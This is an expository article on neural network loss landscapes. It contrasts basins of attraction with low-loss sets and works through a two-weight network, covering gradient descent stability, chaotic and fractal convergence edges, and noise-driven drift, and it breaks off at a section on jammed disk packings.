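# Basins of attraction and low-loss sets: two definitions of a neural network minimum

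## Two definitions of a minimum, and what the volume of each measures

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and the loss measures how bad the fit is for any given weights. Researchers usually picture the loss as a landscape in which the weights are a position, the loss is the height there, and training moves downhill until it reaches a minimum, the bottom of a hollow. They want to know how many minima a network has, how large each one is, and whether training tends to end in the large ones.

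The volume of a minimum depends on which weights count as part of it besides its lowest point. One definition includes all the starting weights from which training reaches that point, called the basin of attraction. The other includes the weights around that point whose loss is below a chosen threshold, called the low-loss set. The basin depends on the optimizer, and the low-loss set depends on the threshold. One minimum can be larger than another under the first definition but smaller under the second.

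### The loss and the ways down it

Write θ for the complete list of a network's weights. A network with D weights has a D-dimensional parameter space, with one axis for each weight, and θ is a point in it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, give the standard form of the loss over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output on the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. When the network predicts numbers, ℓ is usually the squared difference. When it sorts inputs into two classes, labeled +1 and −1, ℓ is usually the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)), where z is the network's output. Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to more than two classes.

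The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the first derivatives of the loss and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient flow moves the weights continuously in the opposite direction, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Gradient descent takes discrete steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and its path approaches that of gradient flow as the step size η goes to zero. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. Fixing the optimizer, the step size, the order of the data and the training time determines a function, called the training map, that takes each setting of starting weights to one setting of final weights.

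A critical point is a θ at which the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, a global minimum if no point anywhere does, and a saddle if it is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps distinguish these cases. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along D perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the sharpness. The number of negative eigenvalues is the index of the critical point. A local minimum has index 0. A mountain pass, where the ground falls along one line and rises along the perpendicular one, has index 1. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flat to second order in the corresponding direction. Such directions are common in neural networks.

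### Why a minimum is rarely a single point

In a network with one hidden layer, the output sums the contributions of the hidden units, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping two units together with their incoming and outgoing weights moves θ to another point in parameter space without changing what the network computes. A layer of n units has n! orderings, and a network with several hidden layers has at least the product of their factorials, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes. A single layer of ten different units therefore gives 3,628,800 copies of every solution. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) add in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that, with the tanh activation, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together also leaves the output unchanged. Ten units have 1,024 sign patterns, which raises the count to about 3.7 billion.

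Permutations and sign flips produce separate copies of a solution. Other symmetries are continuous and extend a solution into a curve or a surface. The ReLU activation, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every α > 0. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this the "positive-scaling symmetry". As α varies over the positive numbers, θ traces a curve of constant loss that goes to infinity at both ends. The attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, have more continuous symmetries. Zhao and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible matrix to the query weights and cancel it by applying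 its inverse to the key weights. A valley is a connected set of minimizers like these, with more than one point and the same loss throughout.

Valleys also arise without any symmetry, because a network often has more weights than its data impose constraints. If D weights are fitted to n examples with b outputs each, using squared error as the loss, an exact fit must satisfy bn equations, so the solutions should form a surface of dimension D − bn. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves this for a single output and a smooth activation, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives the version for b outputs. Neither theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists. If one does, the solutions for a network with a million weights, 50,000 examples and ten outputs form a 500,000-dimensional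 set, which may consist of several pieces.

A network's width can determine whether its global minima are isolated points or connected valleys. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a ReLU network that learns to imitate a target network with k hidden units. If the learner also has k units, it has exactly k! isolated global minima, which differ only in the order of the units. With one more unit, it has infinitely many, because two units can share the output of one target unit in any proportion. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the global minima beyond the minimal width as a union of flat subspaces that form one connected set. If each connected set counts as one minimum, the number of global minima in these networks falls from a factorial at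 the minimal width to 1 when one unit is added.

In classification there may be no minimizer. For a single weight w and a single example with input 1 and label +1, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)) is 0.127 at w = 2 and 0.0067 at w = 5, and it keeps falling as w grows without ever reaching zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this more generally for linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier separates without error. If w* is the weight vector of such a classifier, a small move in the direction of w* from any point lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient cannot vanish at any finite point. Gradient descent then pushes the loss towards zero at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the length of the weight vector grows like log t. The direction of the vector does converge, to that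 of the separator with the widest margin between the classes, but the error in direction shrinks only as 1/log t.

The theorem is about linear predictors. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends a similar margin result to networks whose output scales with a fixed power of their weights, including those trained with cross-entropy. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly therefore stops training while its loss can still fall, without reaching a minimum, unless something such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) prevents this. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limiting direction of the weights, rather than a minimizer, as the meaningful object in separable classification.

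### The attraction basin and the low-loss component

Let M be a minimum or a connected set of minimizers. Its attraction basin is the set of starting weights that end there:

A(M) = {θ₀ : gradient flow, or a given training map, carries θ₀ to M}

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) defines the basin of a stationary point under gradient descent as all the starting weights from which repeated steps converge to it. The step size is part of the update rule, so changing it can change the basin. Real training stops after a finite time, and with cross-entropy there may be no M to converge to. One then has to group the endpoints of training by some further rule, such as whether they lie in the same region of low loss.

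For a threshold c, the sublevel set S(c) = {θ : L(θ) ≤ c} contains every setting of the weights with a loss of c or less. Two points in S(c) belong to the same low-loss component if a continuous path within S(c) connects them. This definition doesn't involve an optimizer, and it still applies when the loss has no minimizer. In the example with one weight and one data point, the low-loss component at c = 0.1 is the half-line from w ≈ 2.25 to infinity.

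Two narrower definitions allow only straight paths. A linear basin is a set of solutions with no barrier on the straight line between any two of them, meaning that the loss along the line never rises above its level at the ends. A star region is the set of points reachable from one trained network along a straight line on which the loss, or another function chosen in its place, stays below a threshold. If the low-loss region is a thin ring, the low-loss component is the whole ring, but a star region is only a short arc of it.

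Papers define valleys and basins differently. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) uses "local valley" for a component of a sublevel set. Sun and colleagues call such a component a "spurious valley" if it contains no global minimum. They call a compact set without a global minimum a "sub-optimal basin" if the loss on it is strictly lower than at all points just outside it. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) defines a basin as a closed convex region in which all sublevel sets are connected and every local minimum is global. None of these definitions mentions an optimizer. A claim that training favors large basins may therefore be about basins of attraction, low-loss sets or convex regions, and readers can tell which only from the paper's own definitions.

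### What the two volumes measure

Training starts from weights drawn at random from some distribution, often a bell curve for each weight. The share of that distribution inside an attraction basin is the chance that a training run ends in the corresponding minimum. The share inside a low-loss component is the chance that the weights lie in it before any training. If someone redraws all the weights until the loss is c or less, the chance that the last draw lies in a given component is that component's share divided by the share of the whole sublevel set.

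Weighting by a distribution is necessary because parameter space has infinite volume and its low-loss components can too. The half-line above, for example, has infinite length, and the ratio of two infinite volumes is undefined.

According to the volume hypothesis, training tends to find the kinds of solution that occupy most of parameter space, and these solutions generalize well, meaning they also do well on examples outside the training set. The hypothesis relates how much of the space a solution occupies, which is its low-loss volume, to how often training finds it, which depends on its basin of attraction. The definitions don't guarantee that the two agree, as an example with one weight shows.

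Let the weight x range from 0 to 10. The loss falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 3.5 and rises to 1 again at x = 7. It then falls to 0 at x = 7.5, stays at 0 until x = 9.5 and climbs to 1 at x = 10. The curve is a V with gentle sides followed by a flat-bottomed valley with steep sides.

Gradient flow moves every starting point left of 7 to 3.5, and every starting point right of 7 to the flat stretch, unless it is already there. If starting points are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the attraction shares are 70% for the V and 30% for the valley.

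Each side of the V rises by 1 over a distance of 3.5, so the V's low-loss width at threshold c is 7c. The valley has a flat stretch of width 2, and each side adds c/2, so its low-loss width is 2 + c.

| Threshold c | Width of the V | Width of the valley | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | valley |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | valley |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 | equal |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | V |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 2.9 | V |
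| 1 | one piece of width 10 | the same piece | no comparison |

At threshold c = 0.1, a random draw has a 21% chance of landing in the valley and a 7% chance of landing in the V. Drawing weights at random until the loss is 0.1 or less would therefore end in the valley three times out of four, while training by gradient flow would end there three times out of ten. Above c = 1/3, the V has the wider low-loss set, just as it has the larger basin of attraction. At c = 1, the two low-loss sets meet at x = 7.

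The attraction shares also depend on the range of starts, the step size and what counts as a single minimum. If the starts lie only between 5 and 10, the V attracts only those between 5 and 7, and its share drops to 40%. Changing the step size can move a start from one basin to the other. At x = 9.8 the slope is 2, so gradient descent with a step size of 2 jumps four units left to 5.8, then descends to the neighbourhood of 3.5. Gradient flow from the same start would stop at 9.5, the near edge of the valley. If each minimizer had its own basin, every point strictly inside the flat stretch would attract only itself, while 7.5 and 9.5 would attract half a unit each. This is why the definition of A(M) allows M to be a connected set.

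The choice of threshold matters far more when there are many weights. Near an isolated minimum with Hessian eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D, all positive, the loss rises approximately as ½ Σ λᵢuᵢ², where uᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th direction. The low-loss component at a small height ε above the minimum is then nearly an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/λᵢ), and its volume grows as ε^(D/2). If k of the directions are exactly flat over some finite stretch, the exponent is only (D − k)/2. At a low enough threshold, the minimum with more flat directions therefore has the larger volume, even if it had the smaller one at higher thresholds. In the interval example, this happens in the row c = 0, where the V has shrunk to a point. An attraction basin has no such local formula because its edge lies where training paths diverge, which may be far from the minimum. For this reason, researchers who estimate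 volumes for trained networks can mostly estimate only the low-loss kind.

### When one set lies inside the other

A bounded low-loss component that contains one minimum and no other critical point lies inside that minimum's basin of attraction under gradient flow. Along the flow, the loss changes at the rate dL/dt = −|∇L|², which is never positive. A path that starts in the component cannot leave it, because the loss would have to rise above c, and cannot run off to infinity, because the component is bounded. The loss keeps falling wherever the gradient is nonzero, and the gradient is zero only at the minimum, so the path converges to the minimum. If the component's critical points are instead those of a single valley, the same argument shows that the path converges to the valley.

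*Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (Netto, Kale and colleagues, 2026) states the result for any function that decreases along the paths of a system. For a network, that function is the loss minus its minimum value. Netto, Kale and colleagues apply the result to an electric generator that must return to synchronous running after a fault. The sets they certified this way covered at most 66% of the generator's true basin.

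The attraction basin is generally not contained in the component. In the interval at c = 0.1, the component of the V is 0.7 wide and its attraction basin is 7 wide. Raising c to just below 1 makes the component fill almost the whole basin, but this is peculiar to one dimension. In higher dimensions, the boundary of an attraction basin typically consists of the points that flow to saddles, as it does for the generator, and the loss varies along that boundary. A component that stops growing at the lowest saddle therefore leaves out every point in the basin with a higher loss than that saddle.

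Each condition in the theorem excludes something that happens in real networks. ReLU rescaling and cross-entropy both produce unbounded components. A component that contains two separate minima is divided between two basins of attraction. A large step can carry the weights out of the component, as happened with the start at 9.8. The theorem is therefore a guide to what to expect from a real network at low thresholds and small step sizes, but it would be hard to verify literally.

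### How components merge as the threshold rises

Think of the threshold as a water level. As it rises, a new pool appears at each local minimum, and two pools become one when the water reaches the lowest pass between them. Akhtiamov and Thomson (2022), in *Connectedness of loss landscapes via the lens of Morse theory*, explain why nothing else can change the number of pools. Morse theory is the branch of mathematics that reconstructs the shape of a space from the critical points of a function on it. When the threshold passes a critical point of index k, the sublevel set gains a piece, and the index determines how this piece attaches. At index 0 it attaches to nothing and forms a new component. At index 1 it is a bridge with two separate ends, which may lie on different components. At index 2 or higher the edge along which it attaches is itself connected, so it can touch only one component.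 (In one dimension a smooth peak has index 1, and the peak at x = 7 plays the part of the pass.)

*Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology* (Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues, 2019) assigns to each non-global local minimum p the saddle q at which its component merges with that of a lower minimum. Equivalently, q is the highest point on the path that has the smallest maximum loss among all paths from p to a lower minimum. Every such path must therefore rise at least L(q) − L(p) above p. A merge tree records every minimum as a branch and every merger as a fork.

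As the loss threshold rises, the number of low-loss components can fall and then rise again. Suppose a loss has three local minima, at heights 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The lower two merge at 0.2, and the third joins them at 0.5. There is 1 component at threshold 0.05, 2 at 0.15, 1 at 0.25, 2 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.6. There are never 3, even though gradient flow has three attraction basins whatever the threshold.

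The theory requires a bounded space and no zero eigenvalues at critical points, and the valleys of a network violate the second condition. Akhtiamov and Thomson propose adding a very small penalty λ|θ|² to the loss, though they admit that the reasoning is loose. The penalty removes the ReLU rescaling valleys because it singles out one scale for each active unit. It does not remove the valleys in attention, because rotating the query and key weights together changes neither the function nor the penalty.

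The same two authors also checked whether small networks end up at minima. They trained three architectures on MNIST and FashionMNIST, two standard sets of small images, and counted the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian after training. On MNIST, a convolutional network with 552 weights had on average 233 negative eigenvalues, and a two-layer network with 7,960 weights had 1,980. They conclude that the optimizers had found deep saddles, which would explain why solutions that look like separate minima are often not separate. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, so many of the negative ones may be negligible. The loss was also cross-entropy, which can keep falling without reaching a minimum, and a run that stops while the loss is still falling has not reached a critical point, either a minimum or a saddle.

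Nobody can trace all the pools in a space of millions of dimensions, and existing computations cover very small parts of it. Barannikov and colleagues tested their algorithm in up to 15 dimensions. For small fully connected networks, they found that all the minima appear and merge within a low part of the loss range, and lower still in deeper networks. In *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024), Xie, Geniesse and colleagues computed merge trees on two-dimensional slices through a trained image classifier, ResNet-20. The slice showed a single minimum and no saddle when the network had its shortcut connections between layers, but the tree had many branches without them. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (2024) draws each branch as a basin whose width is the number of sampled points in it, so the width measures low-loss volume only within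 the slice.

Such a slice can overcount separate low-loss regions. Any path within the plane is also a path in the full space, but two regions that are separate in the plane may be connected through a direction outside it. Separately trained networks are often connected by curved paths of low loss, a finding called mode connectivity.

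## A network with two weights, solved exactly

The smallest network with a valley has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function and one output. If u is the weight into the hidden unit and v the weight out of it, the network turns an input x into uvx. Training on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 1, gives the loss

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

Every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits the example exactly. These pairs form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Multiplying one weight by a positive number and dividing the other by the same number moves a solution along its branch, and flipping both signs moves it to the other branch. All the solutions compute the same function, so they generalize equally well. They differ only in their location in parameter space, which is enough to distinguish the two definitions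 of a minimum.

### Which starts gradient flow carries where

Write r = uv − 1 for the residual, the amount by which the output misses the correct answer. The gradient is (rv, ru). It vanishes on the hyperbola, where r = 0, and at the origin, where the loss is ½. Gradient flow therefore follows

du/dt = −rv, dv/dt = −ru

Along any such path, u² − v² changes at the rate 2u(−rv) − 2v(−ru) = 0, so the path stays on one curve u² − v² = k. If k is not zero, this curve has two pieces, and each piece crosses uv = 1 exactly once. Every path that starts on a piece flows to that crossing. For example, the path that starts at (2.5, 0.5) has k = 6 and ends at about (2.48, 0.40).

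The attraction basin of a single minimizer is therefore a curve, which has zero area. So a random starting point has zero probability of reaching any minimizer chosen in advance, although it almost surely reaches some minimizer.

The branches have much larger basins. Adding the two flow equations gives d(u + v)/dt = −r(u + v), so u + v never changes sign. Trajectories that start with u + v > 0 end on the positive branch, and those that start with u + v < 0 end on the negative one, so each branch's basin is a half-plane. Trajectories that start on the line between the half-planes, u + v = 0, flow into the origin.

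### The low-loss strips

The loss is at or below c when |uv − 1| ≤ √(2c). For c below ½, uv must be positive, so the sublevel set consists of two strips in opposite quadrants, one around each branch. Any path between the strips must cross an axis, where uv = 0 and the loss is ½. The loss along the straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) peaks at this value, at the origin. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle of index 1. The strips touch at the origin when c = ½ and form a single component at every higher threshold.

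Each strip lies inside the half-plane that its branch attracts, even though the strips are unbounded and the containment theorem for bounded components doesn't cover them. The area of a strip between u = a and u = b is 2√(2c) · ln(b/a). At c = 0.005, the stretch from u = 0.1 to u = 10 has area 0.2 · ln 100 ≈ 0.92, and the stretch from 0.01 to 100 has twice that. The logarithm grows without limit as b/a increases, so the whole strip has infinite area at any positive threshold.

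A distribution over the weights makes the shares finite. If both weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, about 2.7% of draws have a loss of 0.005 or less, half of them near each branch. Gradient flow started from the same distribution also reaches each branch half the time. The two definitions agree here only because flipping the signs of both weights swaps the branches.

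The narrower definition based on straight lines gives a different count because it can put solutions from the same valley in different basins. The solutions (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1) lie on the same branch, and a path along the valley joins them at zero loss. The straight line between them passes through (5.05, 5.05), where the loss is about 300. The barrier on this line is 600 times as high as the one between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on different branches.

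### Steps of finite size and the 2/η rule

Gradient descent with step size η replaces (u, v) by (u − ηrv, v − ηru). Multiplying out the new weights gives the new residual:

r′ = r · (1 − η(u² + v²) + η²r(r + 1))

Close to a minimizer r is small, and each step multiplies it by approximately 1 − η(u² + v²). The Hessian at a minimizer has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Because uv = 1, its determinant is zero, and its eigenvalues are 0 along the valley and u² + v² across it. The sharpness is therefore u² + v², and gradient descent is stable at a minimizer only if

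|1 − η · sharpness| < 1, which means sharpness < 2/η

At a sharper minimizer, each step overshoots the valley floor and lands on the opposite side at a higher loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) explains that the same calculation applies to any loss near a minimum. Along a direction with curvature λ, a step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement grows once ηλ exceeds 2.

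In the two-weight network, the sharpness of a minimizer equals its squared distance from the origin. The flattest minimizers are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with sharpness 2, and sharpness grows without bound towards either end of each branch. At η = 0.5 the rule allows sharpness up to 4, so on the positive branch only the minimizers between u = 0.52 and u = 1.93 satisfy it. No minimizer satisfies the rule when η is above 1.

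Finite steps also break the conservation law. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r². As η goes to zero, this factor tends to 1 fast enough that gradient flow conserves u² − v² exactly. At a larger step size, these factors can compound over many steps and move the weights far along the valley.

With η = 0.5, gradient descent from (2.5, 0.5) cannot settle at the minimizer that gradient flow would reach, because its sharpness of 6.3 is too high for this step size. The loss starts at only 0.03, but gradient descent bounces from wall to wall, and the loss climbs to 0.15, 0.62 and 2.16 over the next three steps. The weights become more nearly equal during these bounces. The loss then falls, and the run settles at about (0.96, 1.04), where the sharpness is 2.01. Farid studies the same loss at η = 0.95 and compares the path to a ball thrown out of the stiff part of a channel. In that run, the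 loss rises from 0.064 to 0.66 before the weights settle at a sharpness of 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11.

### The exact convergence region

The stability rule tells us where gradient descent can settle, but not which starts get there. Liang and Montúfar solved this second problem exactly. For η below 1, gradient descent converges to a minimizer from almost every start inside the ellipse

η(u² + v²) − η²(uv − 1) = 4

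and from almost no start outside it. "Almost" leaves out a set of zero area on each side. At η = 0.5 the equation becomes 2u² + 2v² − uv = 15, an ellipse with an area of about 24.3. Gradient flow converged from the whole plane apart from a line.

For a fixed starting point, the same formula gives the largest step size that works, which is 0.63 for (2.5, 0.5) and 0.44 for (3, 1). Earlier proofs covered only step sizes below 1/3 and part of the ellipse.

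The general area is 2π√(4 − η²)/η, which gives the following values.

| Step size η | Area of the starts that converge | Sharpness limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|
| gradient flow | the plane apart from a line | none |
| 0.1 | 125.5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 24.3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| above 1 | 0 | below 2, so no minimizer is stable |

The area is still close to 10.9 just below η = 1 and drops to zero as soon as η passes 1, because the last stable minimizers become unstable there.

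These results let us compare volumes within the valleys, where the symmetry between the branches no longer determines the answer. We split the solutions at sharpness 4 and draw weights from the same bell curves as before. If we redraw the weights until the loss is very low, about 87% of the accepted draws lie near the flatter part. Gradient flow ends in the flatter part from 91.5% of starts. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 converges from about 97% of starts, and all of those runs end there. Both kinds of volume favor the flatter solutions, but we could not have predicted from the low-loss volume that the share of converged runs ending in the flatter part rises to 100% at this step size. The rise follows from the 2/η rule, which has no counterpart in the sublevel sets.

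Inside the ellipse, the basins of the two branches are no longer half-planes. A gradient descent step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηr, which is negative when r > 1/η. At η = 0.5, this happens wherever uv > 3, and the step moves the weights across the line u + v = 0 to the other branch's side. From (1.9, 1.9), gradient flow converges to (1, 1), but gradient descent steps to (−0.58, −0.58) and then converges to (−1, −1).

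The two basins interleave along the diagonal. Gradient descent started at (a, a) ends at (1, 1) for a between 0 and 1.732, at (−1, −1) for a between 1.732 and 2.148, and at (1, 1) again for a between 2.148 and 2.221. The bands continue to alternate, each about a sixth as wide as the one before, and accumulate at a = √5 ≈ 2.236, where the diagonal meets the ellipse. Beyond that point gradient descent diverges. If it starts on the border between two bands, it ends at the saddle.

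### Chaos at the edge of the region

Gradient descent that starts exactly on the ellipse stays on it. In the simplest case at η = 0.5, one step moves (√3, −√3) to (−√3, √3), and the next step moves it back. Gradient flow from the same point converges to the origin.

For the other points of the ellipse, Liang and Montúfar reduce the motion to one variable, z, which is the residual times the step size. Each step replaces z with z³ − 3z, and z always stays between −2 and 2. Writing z = 2 cos θ simplifies this rule, because (2 cos θ)³ − 3(2 cos θ) = 2 cos 3θ. Each step therefore triples the angle and any error in it. An error in the sixteenth decimal place, the usual precision of computer arithmetic, grows to the size of the ellipse in about 34 steps.

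Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable paths grows with their length. Liang and Montúfar prove that it is at least log 3 for gradient descent on this loss, so the number of distinguishable paths of N steps grows at least about as fast as 3^N. Gradient descent also has cycles of every length.

A starting point close to the ellipse follows this chaotic motion for a while before moving to the valley or diverging to infinity. The final minimizer therefore depends on differences in the starting point that are far below any practical precision. Every disc around a point of the edge, however small, contains starting points that converge to the saddle and, for each norm from the smallest possible upward, starting points that converge to a minimizer of that norm.

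Part of this theorem concerns starts that have zero probability of being drawn at random, because minimizers sharper than 2/η attract only a set of zero area. Liang and Montúfar address this with a second theorem, which shows that for any interval of sharpness values between the minimum and 2/η, every such disc contains a set of starts with positive area that end inside the interval. At η = 0.5, random starts from a tiny disc across the edge can therefore reach any final sharpness between 2 and 4, and shrinking the disc doesn't narrow this range.

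The theorem limits what one can say about the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to pick one kind of solution among many that fit equally well. Large steps exclude sharp minimizers, but near the edge they don't reliably select the flattest, the most balanced or the smallest of those that remain. For two scalar weights and η < 1, the same authors also prove that every continuous function of the weights that gradient descent leaves unchanged is constant, so nothing replaces u² − v² as a conserved quantity.

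### A penalty on the weights makes the edge fractal

Weight decay adds ½λ(u² + v²) to the loss. This changes the low-loss sets too, making them simpler. The valleys disappear, and for λ < 1 only two minimizers remain, at u = v = ±√(1 − λ). With λ = 0.2, they lie at ±(0.89, 0.89) and have a loss of 0.18. For thresholds between 0.18 and 0.5, the sublevel set has two bounded components, one around each minimizer. The line u + v = 0 still separates the basins of gradient flow.

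Liang and Montúfar prove that when gradient descent converges to a minimizer, it reaches either the one closest to its starting point or the one farthest from it. A sufficiently small step size guarantees the closest. At larger step sizes, some starting points lead to the closest minimizer and others to the farthest, and both kinds lie arbitrarily close to infinitely many points on the edge of the convergence region.

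The edge is no longer smooth. Plotted with uv on one axis and u² + v² on the other, it consists of three smaller copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on. This happens because the update stretches the part of the plane around the edge and folds it over itself three times, while mapping the edge onto itself. Without the penalty, the update folds the plane in the same way, but the edge it maps onto itself is an ellipse.

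For a target of 0.5 instead of 1, with λ = 0.2, Liang and Montúfar numerically estimated the dimension of this edge as 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. Around a smooth edge, measuring the starting point ten times more precisely makes wrong predictions of the outcome ten times rarer. With a dimension of 1.249, it would make them only about 5.6 times rarer, according to a general scaling relation they cite from the study of chaotic systems.

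Weight decay also allows convergence from some very distant starting points. For a target of 0, the convergence region has been proved to contain thin spikes that extend to infinity, and similar spikes have been observed for other targets. Without weight decay, the region is bounded, apart from a set of zero area.

### What carries over to larger networks

The proofs also cover weights u and v that are vectors of any length whose inner product has to match a target. The convergence region, the chaotic edge and the fractal edge under weight decay all remain. The results also hold for products of two matrices, but only for special initial matrices. If the pairs of columns belonging to different outputs are orthogonal to one another, the problem splits into independent copies of the scalar one. Scaled identity matrices satisfy this condition, but randomly drawn matrices generally don't.

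For networks with polynomial activations, Liang and Montúfar prove a weaker result. For all but finitely many step sizes, the update covers parts of parameter space in the regular way that folding requires, where several points may map to the same point. They don't prove that a folded region covers itself or contains the edge of a basin, and the argument for chaos depends on both.

The other results on larger networks come from experiments. The same authors trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. They held the starting weights fixed and varied the step size η of full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the data. At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η. At larger ones, slight changes in step size made it jump between almost all values below 2/η. On a two-dimensional slice through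 the space of starting weights, the regions that led to good solutions, poor solutions and divergence had borders that looked fractal, with and without weight decay.

A year earlier, Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, had observed such borders along different axes. He trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units from one fixed start, for 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps, and gave each of its two layers its own step size. He colored each pair of step sizes by whether training converged. The border between the two outcomes kept its fine structure as he magnified it by a factor of more than ten billion. It did so in all six conditions he tried, including tanh, ReLU and linear units, small random batches and a single training example.

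Five of the six maps vary only step sizes, so their borders separate step-size settings rather than starting weights. The sixth varies both the average of the initial weights and the step size. The Mandelbrot set is also a map of parameter settings, while a Julia set is a map of starting points, so the edge found by Liang and Montúfar is closer to a Julia set. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand and notes that some of the border must be smooth, because when the first layer's step size is close to zero, only the output layer learns and the problem reduces to linear regression.

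Farid found a coarser version of the same pattern in a single-block transformer. He trained it by full-batch gradient descent at 56 step sizes for each of three random seeds. With one seed, training succeeded at a step size of 2.47 but diverged at 1.68. He tested too few step sizes to measure a fractal dimension, and he does not claim one.

None of these transformer runs came to rest at a minimizer. Their final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07, across step sizes that varied by a factor of 100. So the weights can't settle at a point where the sharpness is above 2/η, but training isn't necessarily about to diverge. In the two-weight network, overshooting moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where they can stop. In the transformer, they kept oscillating with the sharpness near 2/η while the loss slowly fell.

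### Noise that moves the weights along the valley

Farid summarizes a common approximation in which stochastic gradient descent acts like gradient flow with added noise, which grows stronger as the ratio of step size to batch size increases. In the two-weight network, the effect of one kind of noise can be calculated.

Label noise adds a random error ξ to the correct answer at each step, so the update uses 1 + ξ in place of 1. The error is +σ or −σ with equal probability. The residual becomes s = uv − 1 − ξ, and by the same algebra as before, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²s².

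Without noise, s goes to zero as training converges and the factor goes to 1, so u² − v² stops changing. With label noise, s cannot stay at zero. At a minimizer its square is σ², and it averages slightly more than that while the weights jitter around the valley. For small step sizes, u² − v² therefore shrinks approximately as

k(t) ≈ k(0) · e^(−η²σ²t)

after t steps. The sharpness at the minimizer with u² − v² = k is √(k² + 4), so the drift leads towards the flattest point of the branch.

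The drift comes from the curvature of the curves u² − v² = k. A noisy step moves the weights along the tangent to one of these curves, so it lands off the curve, on the side where |k| is smaller, whether the noise was positive or negative. These reductions in |k| accumulate over many steps, even though the effects of the noise on the residual cancel on average.

The drift is much slower than the descent into the valley. With η = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and a start at (3, 1), the weights reach the valley near (2.85, 0.35) within 100 steps. The sharpness there is about 8.2, far below the stability limit of 200, so gradient descent without noise would stay there. With noise, the sharpness falls to about 3.5 after 40,000 steps and 2.1 after 100,000, when the weights are close to (1, 1).

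The attraction basin therefore depends on training time. A run counts as having reached the neighborhood of (1, 1) if it is in the positive valley with a sharpness below 2.1. After 100 steps, the runs that qualify are essentially those that started with u + v > 0 and |u² − v²| < 0.64. After 100,000 steps, the bound on the starting value of |u² − v²| is about 8. The low-loss set, measured with the correct labels, is the same at both times.

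At this step size, the noise does not move runs to the other branch. Each step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηs, which stays positive unless s exceeds 100, and s does not get that large once the weights are in the valley. Runs still end on the branch in the half-plane where they started, except for those that start very far out or very close to the dividing line, but almost all the runs within a half-plane now gather around one point.

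Noise from small batches alone would not have this lasting effect under squared error if the network fits every example exactly. Each example's residual is then zero at a solution, so its gradient is also zero, and it doesn't matter which examples are in the batch. The weights can drift on the way into the valley, but they stop when they reach the floor.

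## Jammed disks: how the choice of optimizer changes the basins

For the two-weight network, we can use algebra to work out where gradient flow ends up from every starting point. In more than a few dimensions, we have to compute each path numerically, and a small error can send it to the wrong minimum. Physicists who study packed particles have measured how often this happens.

Finding a stable packing has the same form as training a network. The positions of all the particles make up one point in a high-dimensional space called configuration space. The energy takes the place of the loss, and a stable packing is a local minimum.

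### Inherent structures

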